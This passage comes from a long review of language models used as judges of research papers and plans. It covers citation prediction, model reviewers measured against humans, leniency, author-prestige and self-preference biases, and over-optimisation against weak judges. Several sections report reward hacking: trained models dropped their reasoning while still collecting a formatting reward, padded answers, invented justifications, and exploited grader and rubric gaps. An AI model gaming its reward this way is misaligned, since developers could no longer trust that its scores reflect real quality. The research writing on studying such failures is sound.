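But papers in the dataset had an average of only 2.07 such citations, so predicting zero for every paper would give an average error of about 2.07, almost as good as the best rubric. Predicting the average for every paper reportedly gave an error of 5.3, which is also puzzling. Because citation counts can't be negative, this error can't be more than twice the average, or about 4.1. The test papers may have had more citations than the rest, or the errors may refer to a different count. Either way, the comparison with human scores is hard to interpret.

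The rubric's scores also depend on how a paper is written. Zhao and colleagues told a model to rewrite papers to raise their scores without changing the results, and the scores rose for both strong and weak papers. In 79% of cases, most human readers preferred the new version, so at least some of the changes made the papers clearer. But if a judge gives the same experiment a higher score after a rewrite, it is partly measuring the writing.

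### Training on the results of experiments

Judges trained on experimental results avoid some of these problems, because popularity doesn't decide which method scores higher on a benchmark. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 this way, and it reached 77% accuracy. They also trained the model to write out its reasoning before answering, using examples of its own reasoning that had led to the right answer. Accuracy was then only 48%, probably because much of that reasoning was unsound even when the answer was right.

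*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* showed that a much smaller model can learn the task. Its best model, with 8 billion parameters, was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Accuracy rose from 71% when the two results were fairly close to about 85% when they were far apart, as it did with larger citation gaps.

The test ideas weren't in the training data, but they came from the same leaderboards and years as the training ideas, so the model could have learned which kinds of method tended to win on each leaderboard. On newer papers from other fields, the same model's accuracy fell to 46%, and the best version reached 49%. GPT-5 scored 46% without any training on the task. These pairs were harder because they had no minimum gap. All these scores are well above the 25% expected from random answers, but the small model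 no longer had a large advantage over GPT-5.

Another weakness of leaderboard labels is that they compare results from different papers, so one method can win because its authors used a larger model or tuned it for longer. Wen and colleagues paired only methods tested in the same paper, which makes the comparison fairer but lets authors favour their own method.

Reinforcement learning caused problems even though the labels were objective. Such labels make the final answer checkable but don't ensure that the explanation is true. One version of the small model stopped writing any reasoning but still received the part of the reward meant for a properly formatted explanation. When the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences before giving its choice. Another version sometimes justified its choice on the grounds that one idea was more recent, although the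 descriptions had no dates.

### Beating reviewers at predicting citations

This evidence shows that a judge can predict citations better than reviewers do. The clearest comparison comes from Hoepner and colleagues' data and doesn't depend on ReviewGuard's doubtful figures. Review scores correlated with citations at about 0.15 for accepted ICLR papers, while the small network's predictions from the title and abstract alone reached 0.43. The two figures come from slightly different sets of papers, but the gap is wide.

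The comparison favored the network because it had been trained on citations, while the reviewers weren't trying to predict them. Models without such training can predict citations less well than reviewers do. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), human scores correlated with citations at 0.568 overall, and at a little over 0.4 within the accepted and rejected groups separately. Three ways of using models as reviewers produced correlations between 0.24 and 0.38. The best of them scored five papers at a time, and its scores still helped to predict citations after the researchers accounted for the human scores. A conference could therefore predict citations better by combining human and model scores.

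So developers can no longer assume that an AI judge will be as weak as human reviewers at predicting citations, but they still don't know how well it would do on papers that haven't been cited yet. ReviewGuard's correlation was 0.71 for papers from 2023 and 0.67 for those from 2024 and 2025. The newer papers had less time to collect citations, but subjects also go in and out of fashion, and a judge trained on past papers has no data on what will be popular next. To test its forecasts, a developer would have to freeze the model, publish its scores for new papers before anyone has cited them, and compare the scores with citation counts a few years later.

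Accuracy also doesn't show that citations are the right thing to predict, because they seem to be a poor guide to whether a finding will replicate. The same problem affects judges of ideas, such as the version of Scientific Judge used as a reward to train Scientific Thinker. A research plan can include a popular method and an impressive expected result before anyone knows whether the method works.

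Combining several outcomes into one target doesn't necessarily help. *HindSight* (2026) scores research ideas by the later impact of published papers, with a weight of 0.6 on citations and 0.4 on the venue. About 8% of its papers appeared at top venues, which earn the full venue score. If the two parts are added, the venue scores of those papers contribute 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.032 to the average overall score, which is only about 0.03. Nearly all of the average would then come from the venue, and so from peer reviewers' decisions, even though citations have the larger weight.

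Keeping the outcomes separate is safer, because the best judge for one may not be the best for another. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* ranked five ways of using a model as a reviewer by how well they matched human scores, citations and acceptance decisions. The three rankings all differed, and no method came first in all of them. A developer who wants to find papers that will be widely cited may therefore pick the wrong judge by choosing the one that agrees best with reviewers.

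## Testing model reviewers against people and outcomes

A model reviewer can write helpful criticism and still give scores that are useless for choosing between papers. Researchers have tested model reviewers in three ways, and people often treat success in one as success in all. The first compares how useful model-written and human-written reviews are. The second checks whether a model's scores match human scores or decisions. The third, which is the rarest, checks whether its scores predict an outcome that reviewers don't control, such as citations or replication. A developer who wants to use the score as a reward needs the third kind of test.

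### Whether the written review is more useful

The strongest result in favour of AI comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). The study used 124 draft papers and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before the authors submit them to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality high or very high, so the human reviews were probably better than most. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same anonymised drafts under the same instructions. GPT-5.5, from a different company, then compared each human review with Claude's review of the same draft.

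In Turner's *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (2026), three former journal editors compared AI and human reviews without knowing that AI had written any of them. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (87%), though with so few judgements the true figure could be anywhere from about 70% to 95%. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review every time. Human reviewers got facts about the drafts wrong roughly three times as often as the AI did, and the AI cited no invented sources.

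Models may rate text written by other models more highly, so King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. The AI reviews kept their lead, as they did when the comparison covered only reviews of similar length. Still, the editors' judgments are better evidence than GPT-5.5's. At the editors' rate, GPT-5.5 would have picked the human review in about 18 of the 134 pairs, but it never did. AI reviews may usually be better, as GPT-5.5's choices imply, but GPT-5.5 can't identify the exceptions.

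The result doesn't show that AI can choose which papers to publish. RapidPeer tells its reviewers to help the author and not to focus on whether the paper suits a particular journal. King and Worthington also didn't measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate individual criticisms instead of whole reviews. The scientists judged whether each of 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had supported it with evidence. On a measure that combined all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper.

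That measure favours short reviews. Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, and the AI reviewers averaged 4.2, while human reviewers averaged 8.8. If the best-rated human wrote a typical number of criticisms and 48.2% were good, that would be about four good criticisms, compared with two or three from GPT-5.2. An editor who wants to find as many real problems as possible might still prefer the human.

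Pairs of AI reviewers also overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers, so adding a second model contributes less than adding a second person would.

This may help explain why another comparison favoured human reviewers. In the *Postgraduate Medical Journal*, Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok compared ChatGPT's reviews of 119 *BMJ Open* articles with the human reviews. The human reviews contained more detailed and varied points, and *Just Ask the Model* adds that the AI reviews focused less on interpretation and originality. The studies used different models, but they also measured different things, and a set of AI reviews can contain better criticisms on average while covering fewer topics.

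In a smaller study, *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026), two editors compared human and AI reviews of 40 cardiology manuscripts without knowing which was which. They rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

### What happened when a conference used AI reviews

At AAAI's 2026 conference, an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2.

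The AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria. Their largest lead, 0.67 points, was for identifying technical errors. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain errors and to exaggerate minor problems. The most common complaint in the written comments was poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact. This fits with *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found that reviewers who seemed to have used a language model wrote less about originality.

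The survey was voluntary, so people with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to answer. Everyone also knew which review came from AI. Only 575 responses were authors' ratings of AI reviews, so they covered at most 2.5% of the papers.

Biswas and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on opinion. They used a model to insert 783 errors into published papers, one at a time, and checked whether the system's reviews mentioned them. The reviews caught 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a model given a single prompt. They caught 76% of the errors that affected a paper's correctness but only 45% of those that affected its significance. The test is easy to repeat whenever the model changes, although inserted errors may be easier to find than the ones authors make.

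About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, but only 14% of committee members said an AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. The system gave no scores or recommendations, so the deployment can't show whether it would score papers well.

### Whether the score matches human judgement

Many model reviewers give nearly every paper a score in the same narrow range. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), GPT-4o reviewed a random sample of 2025 conference papers with no human involved and gave almost all of them a 6 or 7, including those that human reviewers had rated very low. Human reviewers who appeared to have used a language model separated good papers from bad ones much better than GPT-4o did.

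A tester should check separately whether a model ranks papers in the right order and whether its scores are too high or too low. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, GPT-4o-mini rated 232 conference papers from their titles and abstracts. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.42 with human scores. But with 6 as the pass mark, it rejected only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6.

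The researchers then tried the model on all 11,513 scored submissions and moved the pass mark so that the model rejected 59.5% of papers, the same share as under the human scores. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.004 to 0.112. A single human reviewer, compared with the others on the same paper, reached 0.341. The original pass mark was therefore part of the problem, but the model also ordered papers much worse than a person did.

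The correlation was also lower for all submissions (0.20) than for the small sample (0.42). The small sample had roughly equal numbers of papers at most score levels, which made it easier to rank than a real conference's submissions.

Changing the prompt can help correct a model's average score but worsen its ranking of papers. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) gave models examples of past scores and told them to score lower. Their average scores moved closer to the human averages, but their rank correlation with human scores fell.

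Newer models do better at separating clear cases. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed ICLR papers that the conference had rejected, accepted as posters or chosen for talks. All three tended to give accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones. The study reports 100 papers in each group, but its test statistics fit 50 better. If 50 is right, a random accepted paper outscored a random rejected one about 79% of the time for GPT-5.4, 75% for Claude and 69% for Gemini, counting ties as half.

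The equivalent figure for human ratings is about 92%, but the comparison favors the human ratings because area chairs used them to make the decisions. The same advantage affects the finding that human ratings, unlike the models' scores, separated talks from posters. Two NeurIPS committees that chose their best papers independently also hardly agreed with each other.

### The finance and accounting study

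A journal's decision is harder to predict, because a model can't learn it from public reviews. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), Lu, Luo and Yu had GPT-4o review papers from leading 2024 finance conferences, then checked which ones the top three finance journals had published within two years. This tests agreement with people, because reviewers and editors made the decisions, although they made them after GPT-4o had scored the papers.

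A paper that GPT-4o scored one standard deviation higher was 2.9 percentage points more likely to be published, a 44% increase over the average publication rate of 6.5%. The plausible range for the gain is about 0.3 to 5.5 points. This estimate controls for the authors' universities, publication records and editorial experience.

GPT-4o also gave separate scores for correctness, clear writing, originality and significance. Only the first two predicted publication. Giving it a well-known guide for referees that stresses importance didn't help. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 41 accounting papers, and again when they repeated the finance test with GPT-5. They conclude that models can check whether research is correct but not whether it is important.

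The evidence for such a sharp division is weak. Only 18 of the 276 finance papers in the main analysis and five of the accounting papers reached a top journal. With GPT-5, the estimated effects were 0.68 for correctness and 0.39 for significance, each with a standard error of 0.29. Only the correctness effect is statistically significant, but the difference between the two effects is smaller than its own standard error.

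Range restriction may also make the models look less able than they are, because conference committees had already selected these papers, partly for their importance. Still, the AAAI survey and its test with inserted errors support the same conclusion. Developers therefore have good reason to test scores for soundness and significance separately, since an overall score can hide the difference. For GPT-4o, the correctness score alone predicted publication better than the overall score did.

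### The AI Scientist's reviewer

The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI, generates ideas, runs machine learning experiments and writes papers about them. It includes a model reviewer, which its developers have compared with human reviewers since the first version. In *The AI Scientist* (2024), the model reviewer matched ICLR's decisions on 70% of 500 papers. The developers compared this with a figure of 73% for human reviewers, taken from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment.

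In the later version, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a model writes five reviews of each paper, then acts as area chair and decides whether to accept it. Yamada and colleagues report that it performs about as well as human reviewers. Their main measure is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the model accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects.

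| | Human reviewers at NeurIPS 2021 | AI reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | AI reviewer, papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Rejected papers that it would accept | 17% | 45% | 52% |
| Accepted papers that it would reject | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The human and AI reviewers have the same balanced accuracy on recent papers, but the AI reviewer accepts too many papers and the human reviewers accept too few. Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and accepts 320, about the rate at ICLR in 2025. At the rates in the table, the AI reviewer would accept about 620 papers, of which the conference accepted 43%. Human reviewers would accept about 270, of which the conference accepted 57%. The AI reviewer would miss fewer good papers, but more than half of the papers it accepted would be ones the conference had rejected.

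Yamada and colleagues also report a higher F1 score for the AI reviewer, 0.67 on the 2025 papers against 0.49 for people. F1 combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that were right with the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepted. It gives no credit for correct rejections, and a reviewer that accepted every paper in the 2025 sample would score about 0.61. Anyone testing a lenient judge should therefore compare it with one that accepts everything.

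The AI Scientist's developers use this reviewer to judge papers written by AI systems, and they report that newer models produce better papers. But they compared the reviewer's decisions with human ones on papers written by people. Human reviewers assessed only three of the AI papers, at a workshop that accepted 70% of its submissions, and one scored high enough to be accepted.

### Whether the score predicts later impact

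Kim and colleagues note that most evaluations of model reviewers have compared their scores or accept-or-reject recommendations with those of human reviewers. Much less research compares the scores with later outcomes, and it mostly uses citations as the outcome. Some of these studies, such as *ReviewGuard*, first train the model on citations, so they don't show how well a model reviewer would do without that training.

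*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) tested nine open-weight models without such training, using papers from OpenReview. Human scores correlated with citations over five years at 0.14, and scores from gpt-oss-120b, the best of the models, correlated at 0.21. At these correlations, the more cited of two random papers would get the higher human score about 54% of the time and the higher model score about 57% of the time.

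The difference between 0.21 and 0.14 could be due to chance. A follow-up analysis of the papers with impact data had 339 usable papers for gpt-oss-120b and 976 for another model. Even with 976 papers, the difference would be less than two standard errors.

Akella and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise papers that human reviewers had missed. They assembled highly cited papers that reviewers had rated well, highly cited papers that reviewers had underrated, and less cited papers that reviewers had overrated. Given one paper from the most-cited 1% of its field and one from outside that 1%, gpt-oss-120b scored the highly cited paper higher 60% of the time. Human reviewers did so 57% of the time, and another leading model did so 53% of the time.

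This comparison puts human reviewers at a disadvantage. Two of the three groups consist of papers they misjudged, and none consists of ordinary papers they correctly rated low. A judge that made different mistakes could beat them on this set and still do worse on a conference's full list of submissions. The 60% includes highly cited papers that reviewers had recognised, so it doesn't show how many of the missed ones the model would have recognised.

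The models were weak at judging unusual work. Scores from gpt-oss-120b had a correlation of −0.21 with disruptiveness, compared with −0.09 for human scores.

By contrast, *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* found that human scores predicted citations better than model scores did for the 126 ICLR papers with citation data. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) cites an analysis in which ChatGPT's quality scores matched citations much more closely in some fields than in others, so a good result in machine learning may not carry over to biology.

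### When the model already knows the reception

Training data may explain part of the disagreement between those two tests. Akella and colleagues' test used five-year citation counts, so its papers were at least five years old and came out long before the models did. The models' training data may have included later work that praised those papers, or textbooks that used their methods. GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, came out before authors submitted the ICLR 2025 papers.

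Recognising even a few famous papers can make a weak judge look much better. Suppose a model recognises the famous paper in one pair out of five and always picks it, correctly, and gets 55% of the other pairs right. Its accuracy will be 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 55% = 64%, but it would drop to 55% on new papers.

One check is to ask the model what happened to each paper. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o each paper's title and authors, its answers listed the publication status as unknown for 90% of the papers. It occasionally labeled a paper as published, but these labels were wrong more often than right. GPT-5, which has later training data, named the correct journal for four finance papers. The researchers removed two of these from the analysis because they had been submitted or posted online before GPT-5's training data ended.

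Another check is to compare a model's results on papers from before and after the end of its training data. The AI Scientist's reviewer scored 69% on the earlier papers and 66% on the later ones, but each figure has a margin of error of 3 or 4 points, so the drop may be due to chance. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) also cites evidence that models don't seem to know details such as which journal published a particular article.

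These checks can miss the advantage a model gets when its training data shows which topics later became popular, even if the data doesn't include the paper being tested. It may also have affected the test of Scientific Judge. A tester can estimate this advantage by giving the model only each paper's topic and date. If the model predicts citations nearly as well as it did from the full paper, judging the research probably contributed little to its accuracy. The cleanest test uses only papers and outcomes newer than the model's training data.

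### Leniency

Many model reviewers are too generous, especially to weak papers. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* covers 300 manuscripts submitted to ophthalmology journals. Human reviewers rejected 73% of them, while ChatGPT and Gemini each rejected 2%. The models in Akella and colleagues' study typically scored papers 3 to 5 points higher than people did on a 10-point scale.

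The model reviewers' scores differed from the human scores by an average of 4.5 to 6.2 points on the papers people rated lowest, but by about 1 point or less on the papers people rated highest. This pattern doesn't show that the models can recognise good work, because a judge that gave every paper an 8 would also be close to the human score for good papers and far off for bad ones.

A tester can detect leniency by including papers with known serious faults and counting how many the model rejects. Reporting how many papers share each score also helps. GPT-4o-mini gave its top score to 87 of the 232 papers in the sample, so nobody could have used its ratings to choose the best 20. Average error doesn't reveal these ties, because subtracting a constant from every score can reduce the error but leaves the ties in place.

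Leniency also differs between models. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored rejected papers about as strictly as people did, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them more leniently. A developer therefore needs to repeat the check after switching models.

### Author prestige

Famous names often influence human reviewers. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 65% of reviewers who saw only an unknown author's name recommended rejecting a finance manuscript, compared with 23% of those who saw only a Nobel laureate's. They also cite an economics study in which some models rated papers higher when the researchers attributed them to prominent authors or institutions.

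Their own study found no sign that prestige explained GPT-4o's success, even though its input included the authors' names. In that sample, the measures of prestige didn't predict publication, so prestige wasn't the source of the model's accuracy. Famous names may still have raised its scores.

To measure how much author names affect a model's scores, a tester can give the model the same paper with the names removed, with unknown names and with famous ones, then average the score differences across many papers. A few papers won't be enough, because scores vary even when the input stays the same. When GPT-4o-mini rated the ICLR submissions three times, the intraclass correlation between runs was only 0.42.

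### Preference for model-written text

If model reviewers prefer text written by models, they will overrate AI-generated research in any comparison with human work. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that model reviewers gave papers written by language models higher scores than matched human papers. When people judged the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the model-written paper, they preferred the human paper in 57% of judgements and the model-written one in 33%.

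Those percentages come from 17 judgements against 10, with three ties, so people may have had no real preference. Choosing the most extreme pairs also made disagreement more likely, since some of the gaps were probably large by chance. The result suggests that the model reviewers overrated those 15 papers, but it can't show how much they overrate model-written papers in general.

Sharma and colleagues show how a tester could mistake leniency towards weak papers for favouritism towards model-assisted ones. Reviewers who seemed to have used a language model scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and papers that seemed to be partly model-written 0.63 points higher, a difference of 0.38 points. But the model-assisted papers were weaker on average, and these reviewers were more generous to all weak papers. When Sharma and colleagues compared different reviews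 of the same paper, the difference shrank to about 0.10 points, which could be due to chance.

The way a paper presents its results can mislead a model reviewer about how good the research is. A tester should therefore compare papers that people consider equally good. It is even better to give the model reviewer two versions of one paper, the author's original and a model's paraphrase, after a person has confirmed that the content is the same. Using reviewers from several companies shows whether each favours its own model's writing.

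## Deciding how hard to optimise against a weak judge

A judge whose scores correlate with real value at 0.2 picks the better of two papers only about 56% of the time. It can still be useful, because a developer can run it on thousands of candidates and keep the highest-scoring one. Using it as a training reward is riskier, because training changes what a model writes, and a judge that works on ordinary papers may fail on the new output.

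### What selecting by a weak score gains

Put scores and real value on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume that both follow a bell curve and correlate at *r*. Each item's value is then

value = *r* × score + √(1 − *r*²) × luck,

where luck covers everything that affects value but not the score. Choosing the item with the highest score does nothing for its luck, which is zero on average. So the best-scored of *n* items has an expected value of

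*r* × (expected maximum of *n* draws from a bell curve).

The highest of 100 draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing with a judge whose *r* is 0.2 gains 0.2 × 2.51 = 0.50 standard deviations. A perfect judge would give the full 2.51. In the table, the first two columns of results are in standard deviations above the average item. The last two give the expected value of the chosen item as a multiple of the average, assuming that value is as uneven as citations within a field.

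| Candidates | Gain at *r* = 0.2 | Gain at *r* = 0.4 | Skewed value, *r* = 0.2 | Skewed value, *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.4 times | 1.9 times |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.7 times | 2.9 times |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 2.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 2.4 times | 5.3 times |

When *r* is 0.2, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the gain only from 0.50 to 0.77. Doubling *r* to 0.4 raises it to 1.00 with the original 100 candidates. Reaching 1.00 without improving *r* would take about two million candidates, so a developer will usually benefit more from a better judge than from more ideas.

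A weak judge is poor at finding the very best work. At an *r* of 0.2, an item in the top 1% by score has a 3% to 4% chance of being in the true top 1%, compared with 1% for an item chosen at random. At 0.4 the chance is about 9%. A developer who used the weaker judge to choose fifty of ten thousand ideas to test would find about one of the true best fifty.

The *r* in these calculations is the correlation across the candidates being judged. If one model wrote them all and they are very similar, *r* may be lower than the correlation measured on human papers.

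### When a few items have most of the value

A weak judge looks better when value is skewed. If its scores correlate with the logarithm of value at *r* = 0.2, the item it scores highest out of 100 is worth 1.7 times the average, though a perfect judge would find one worth about ten times the average.

Most of that gain comes from rare successes. The median pick is worth only about 0.9 times the average item, because a few enormously valuable items raise the average. A developer should see the benefit over hundreds of uses of the judge, but probably not from a single use.

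The calculation also assumes that the judge is as accurate at the top of the range as elsewhere. If the judge underrates the most original work, selecting harder will remove the items that hold most of the value.

### Why training is riskier than selection

Selection can only return something the original model would have written anyway. Training makes high-scoring kinds of text more common, and after enough steps the model may write plans unlike anything in the papers the developer used to measure *r*.

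*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

The noise in a weak judge's scores mostly cancels out over many training examples, but the model can learn to exploit the bias. In this description, reward hacking happens when training increasingly optimises for that bias instead of for quality.

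A high correlation between a judge's scores and real quality offers little protection once a model is optimised against that judge. Suppose the judge scores a research plan by its real quality plus a bonus for each experiment it lists. Among human plans, quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the total bonus has one of only 0.2, because researchers seldom list more experiments than they can afford. If quality and the bonus are independent, the scores correlate with quality at 1/√1.04 = 0.98. But a model has no budget to limit it, so it may learn to list many more experiments. If that raises the bonus by 3 points and lowers quality by 1, its plans score 2 points higher even though they are worse.

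### Over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* means training or selecting so hard on a judge's score that the score rises while real quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it at OpenAI using ordinary instructions instead of research. Collecting enough human opinions was too expensive, so a large model stood in for people as the "gold" judge. The researchers trained smaller judges on its preferences, then optimised against them and tracked the gold score.

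The gold score first rose and then fell. For selection of the best of *n* answers, it followed the formula

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the judge, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model. For the best of *n*, this divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, or at the best of about 1,400 answers. By the best of 60,000 it has fallen to 1.16. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on data up to 1,000 answers and then used it to predict results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning also produced a rise and a fall, with a slightly different formula.

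Independent, bell-shaped noise can't explain the fall. If a score is real value plus noise of this kind, a fixed share of any rise in the selected score is real. That share is *r*², which is only 4% when *r* is 0.2 but is never negative. So the judges in the experiment must have made another kind of error.

A weak judge may have a consistent bias, or it may give a few outputs wildly exaggerated scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that when a judge's errors have such heavy tails, a model can reach extremely high scores with almost no gain in true value, even under a penalty for moving away from the original model. When errors are independent of value and have light tails, the same penalty allows real gains. A score capped at 10 can't be exaggerated this way, but a judge that gives a 10 to any plan containing a particular phrase would cause a similar problem.

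Larger judges and more training data helped in the OpenAI experiments. Judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising KL divergence from the original model worked like stopping optimisation early. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a given amount of data can take a developer. In their model, the largest possible gain grows as

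√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Once *K* passes roughly log *M*, further optimisation gains nothing and may do harm. The logarithm makes data an expensive way to improve. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%.

They tested the part about data with a model of 70 billion parameters as the gold judge. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gains. For the smallest judge, though, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as its square root, so the exact form is less certain than the finding that gains grow slowly. Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimising against a judge is much like using noisy comparisons to pick the highest of many draws from a bell curve. The table above is based on the same assumption.

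### Training on rubrics drawn from papers

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, a December 2025 Meta study, applied this kind of training to research plans. A language model read published papers and wrote up to three research goals from each, with 15 requirements that a good plan for each goal must meet. Claude 4 Sonnet cut each list of requirements to ten and kept the best goal from each paper. The machine learning part of the data had 6,872 training goals.

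The model in training, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, was given only the goal and wrote a plan. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plan using the rubric and a reference solution. A copy can be useful as a grader because checking a plan against a rubric is easier than writing a plan without one. The plan got credit for a rubric item only if the relevant part broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and making efficient use of money and effort. The reward was the share of items satisfied, minus 1 if the plan ran over 750 words. Without this limit, training had made plans much longer.

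Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 goals, with three experts judging each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of judgements and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's.

| Question put to the experts | Judgements that favoured the trained model |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
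| Would lead to better results | 73.4% |
| More thorough and sound | 72.5% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

The trained model's plans were more complete but harder to carry out. Experts still expected them to give better results, but nobody carried out the plans. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, reviewers also thought the AI system's ideas would be more effective, but changed their minds after researchers tried them.

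The experts were unanimous on 33 goals and favoured the trained model on 31 of them. Independent judgements would produce about this much agreement. If each expert had a 70% chance of preferring the trained plan, whatever the goal, all three would choose it for about 34 goals in 100 and all three would reject it for about 3. The study is good evidence that experts preferred the trained plans on average, but much weaker evidence that they could tell for which goals the training had worked.

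Model graders were no more reliable on single plans. The majority verdict of three leading models agreed with the experts' consensus more than chance would predict, but the agreement was low (kappa = 0.297).

Over-optimisation appeared within a few hundred steps. The frozen grader's scores kept rising, but after about step 120 the scores from Claude 4 Sonnet, the held-out grader, began to diverge from them. Later plans had more unnecessary detail. The frozen grader rated them as better on efficient use of money and effort, while Claude rated them as worse, and the experts' low marks for feasibility suggest that Claude's ratings were right. The researchers used the version from step 100 for their main results.

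Claude had also chosen the training goals and rubrics and was one of the three models in the final jury, so it was not fully independent. The model-graded results may overstate how good the trained model is. The expert comparison doesn't have this problem.

The Meta study also found that a KL penalty worsened results. In a trial with a smaller model, Claude judged 29.7% of rubric items satisfied without the penalty and 23.3% with it. The penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, which limits real improvement as well as exploitation of the judge. A developer who drops it has to watch for over-optimisation in some other way.

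### Stronger graders and incomplete rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors by the grader, which may give credit for rubric items the answer doesn't satisfy, from gaps in the rubric, which may leave out something important.

To study the first, they trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader and had a panel of three frontier models check the results. They measured the share of rubric items newly credited to the model that the whole panel rejected. With the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Typical grading mistakes were accepting half of a two-part requirement and crediting a claim that the answer only implied.

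The same study also tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a grader. It wrongly gave credit on 37% of all the medical items and 31% of the science items. The Meta study used a version of this model, but told it to list a plan's weaknesses before marking, which made it stricter.

A better grader didn't solve the second problem. After a model was trained in medicine with the strong grader, frontier models that saw the rubric preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and far less concise.

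About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 9% to faults it should avoid. A rubric can easily list five things to mention, but an answer can be wrong or bloated in too many ways to list. A developer could add items to a research-plan rubric that deduct marks for an unnecessary experiment or an unaffordable step, though these would catch only the faults someone had thought of.

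An easy way to make a rubric harder to exploit is to vary which items are used during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a random 30% to 50% of the items at each step, using the same subset for every answer to a question so that the scores stayed comparable. On science questions, a stronger held-out judge gave models trained with half the items dropped an average score of 57.4% at the end of training, compared with 50.4% for models trained with the full rubric.

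Stopping training earlier would have helped more than dropout. With the full rubric, the held-out score peaked at 67.5% around step 200, ten points above the average late in training with dropout. Dropout hardly changed the peak score, so it mainly helps when a developer trains for too long.

### Training on predicted citations

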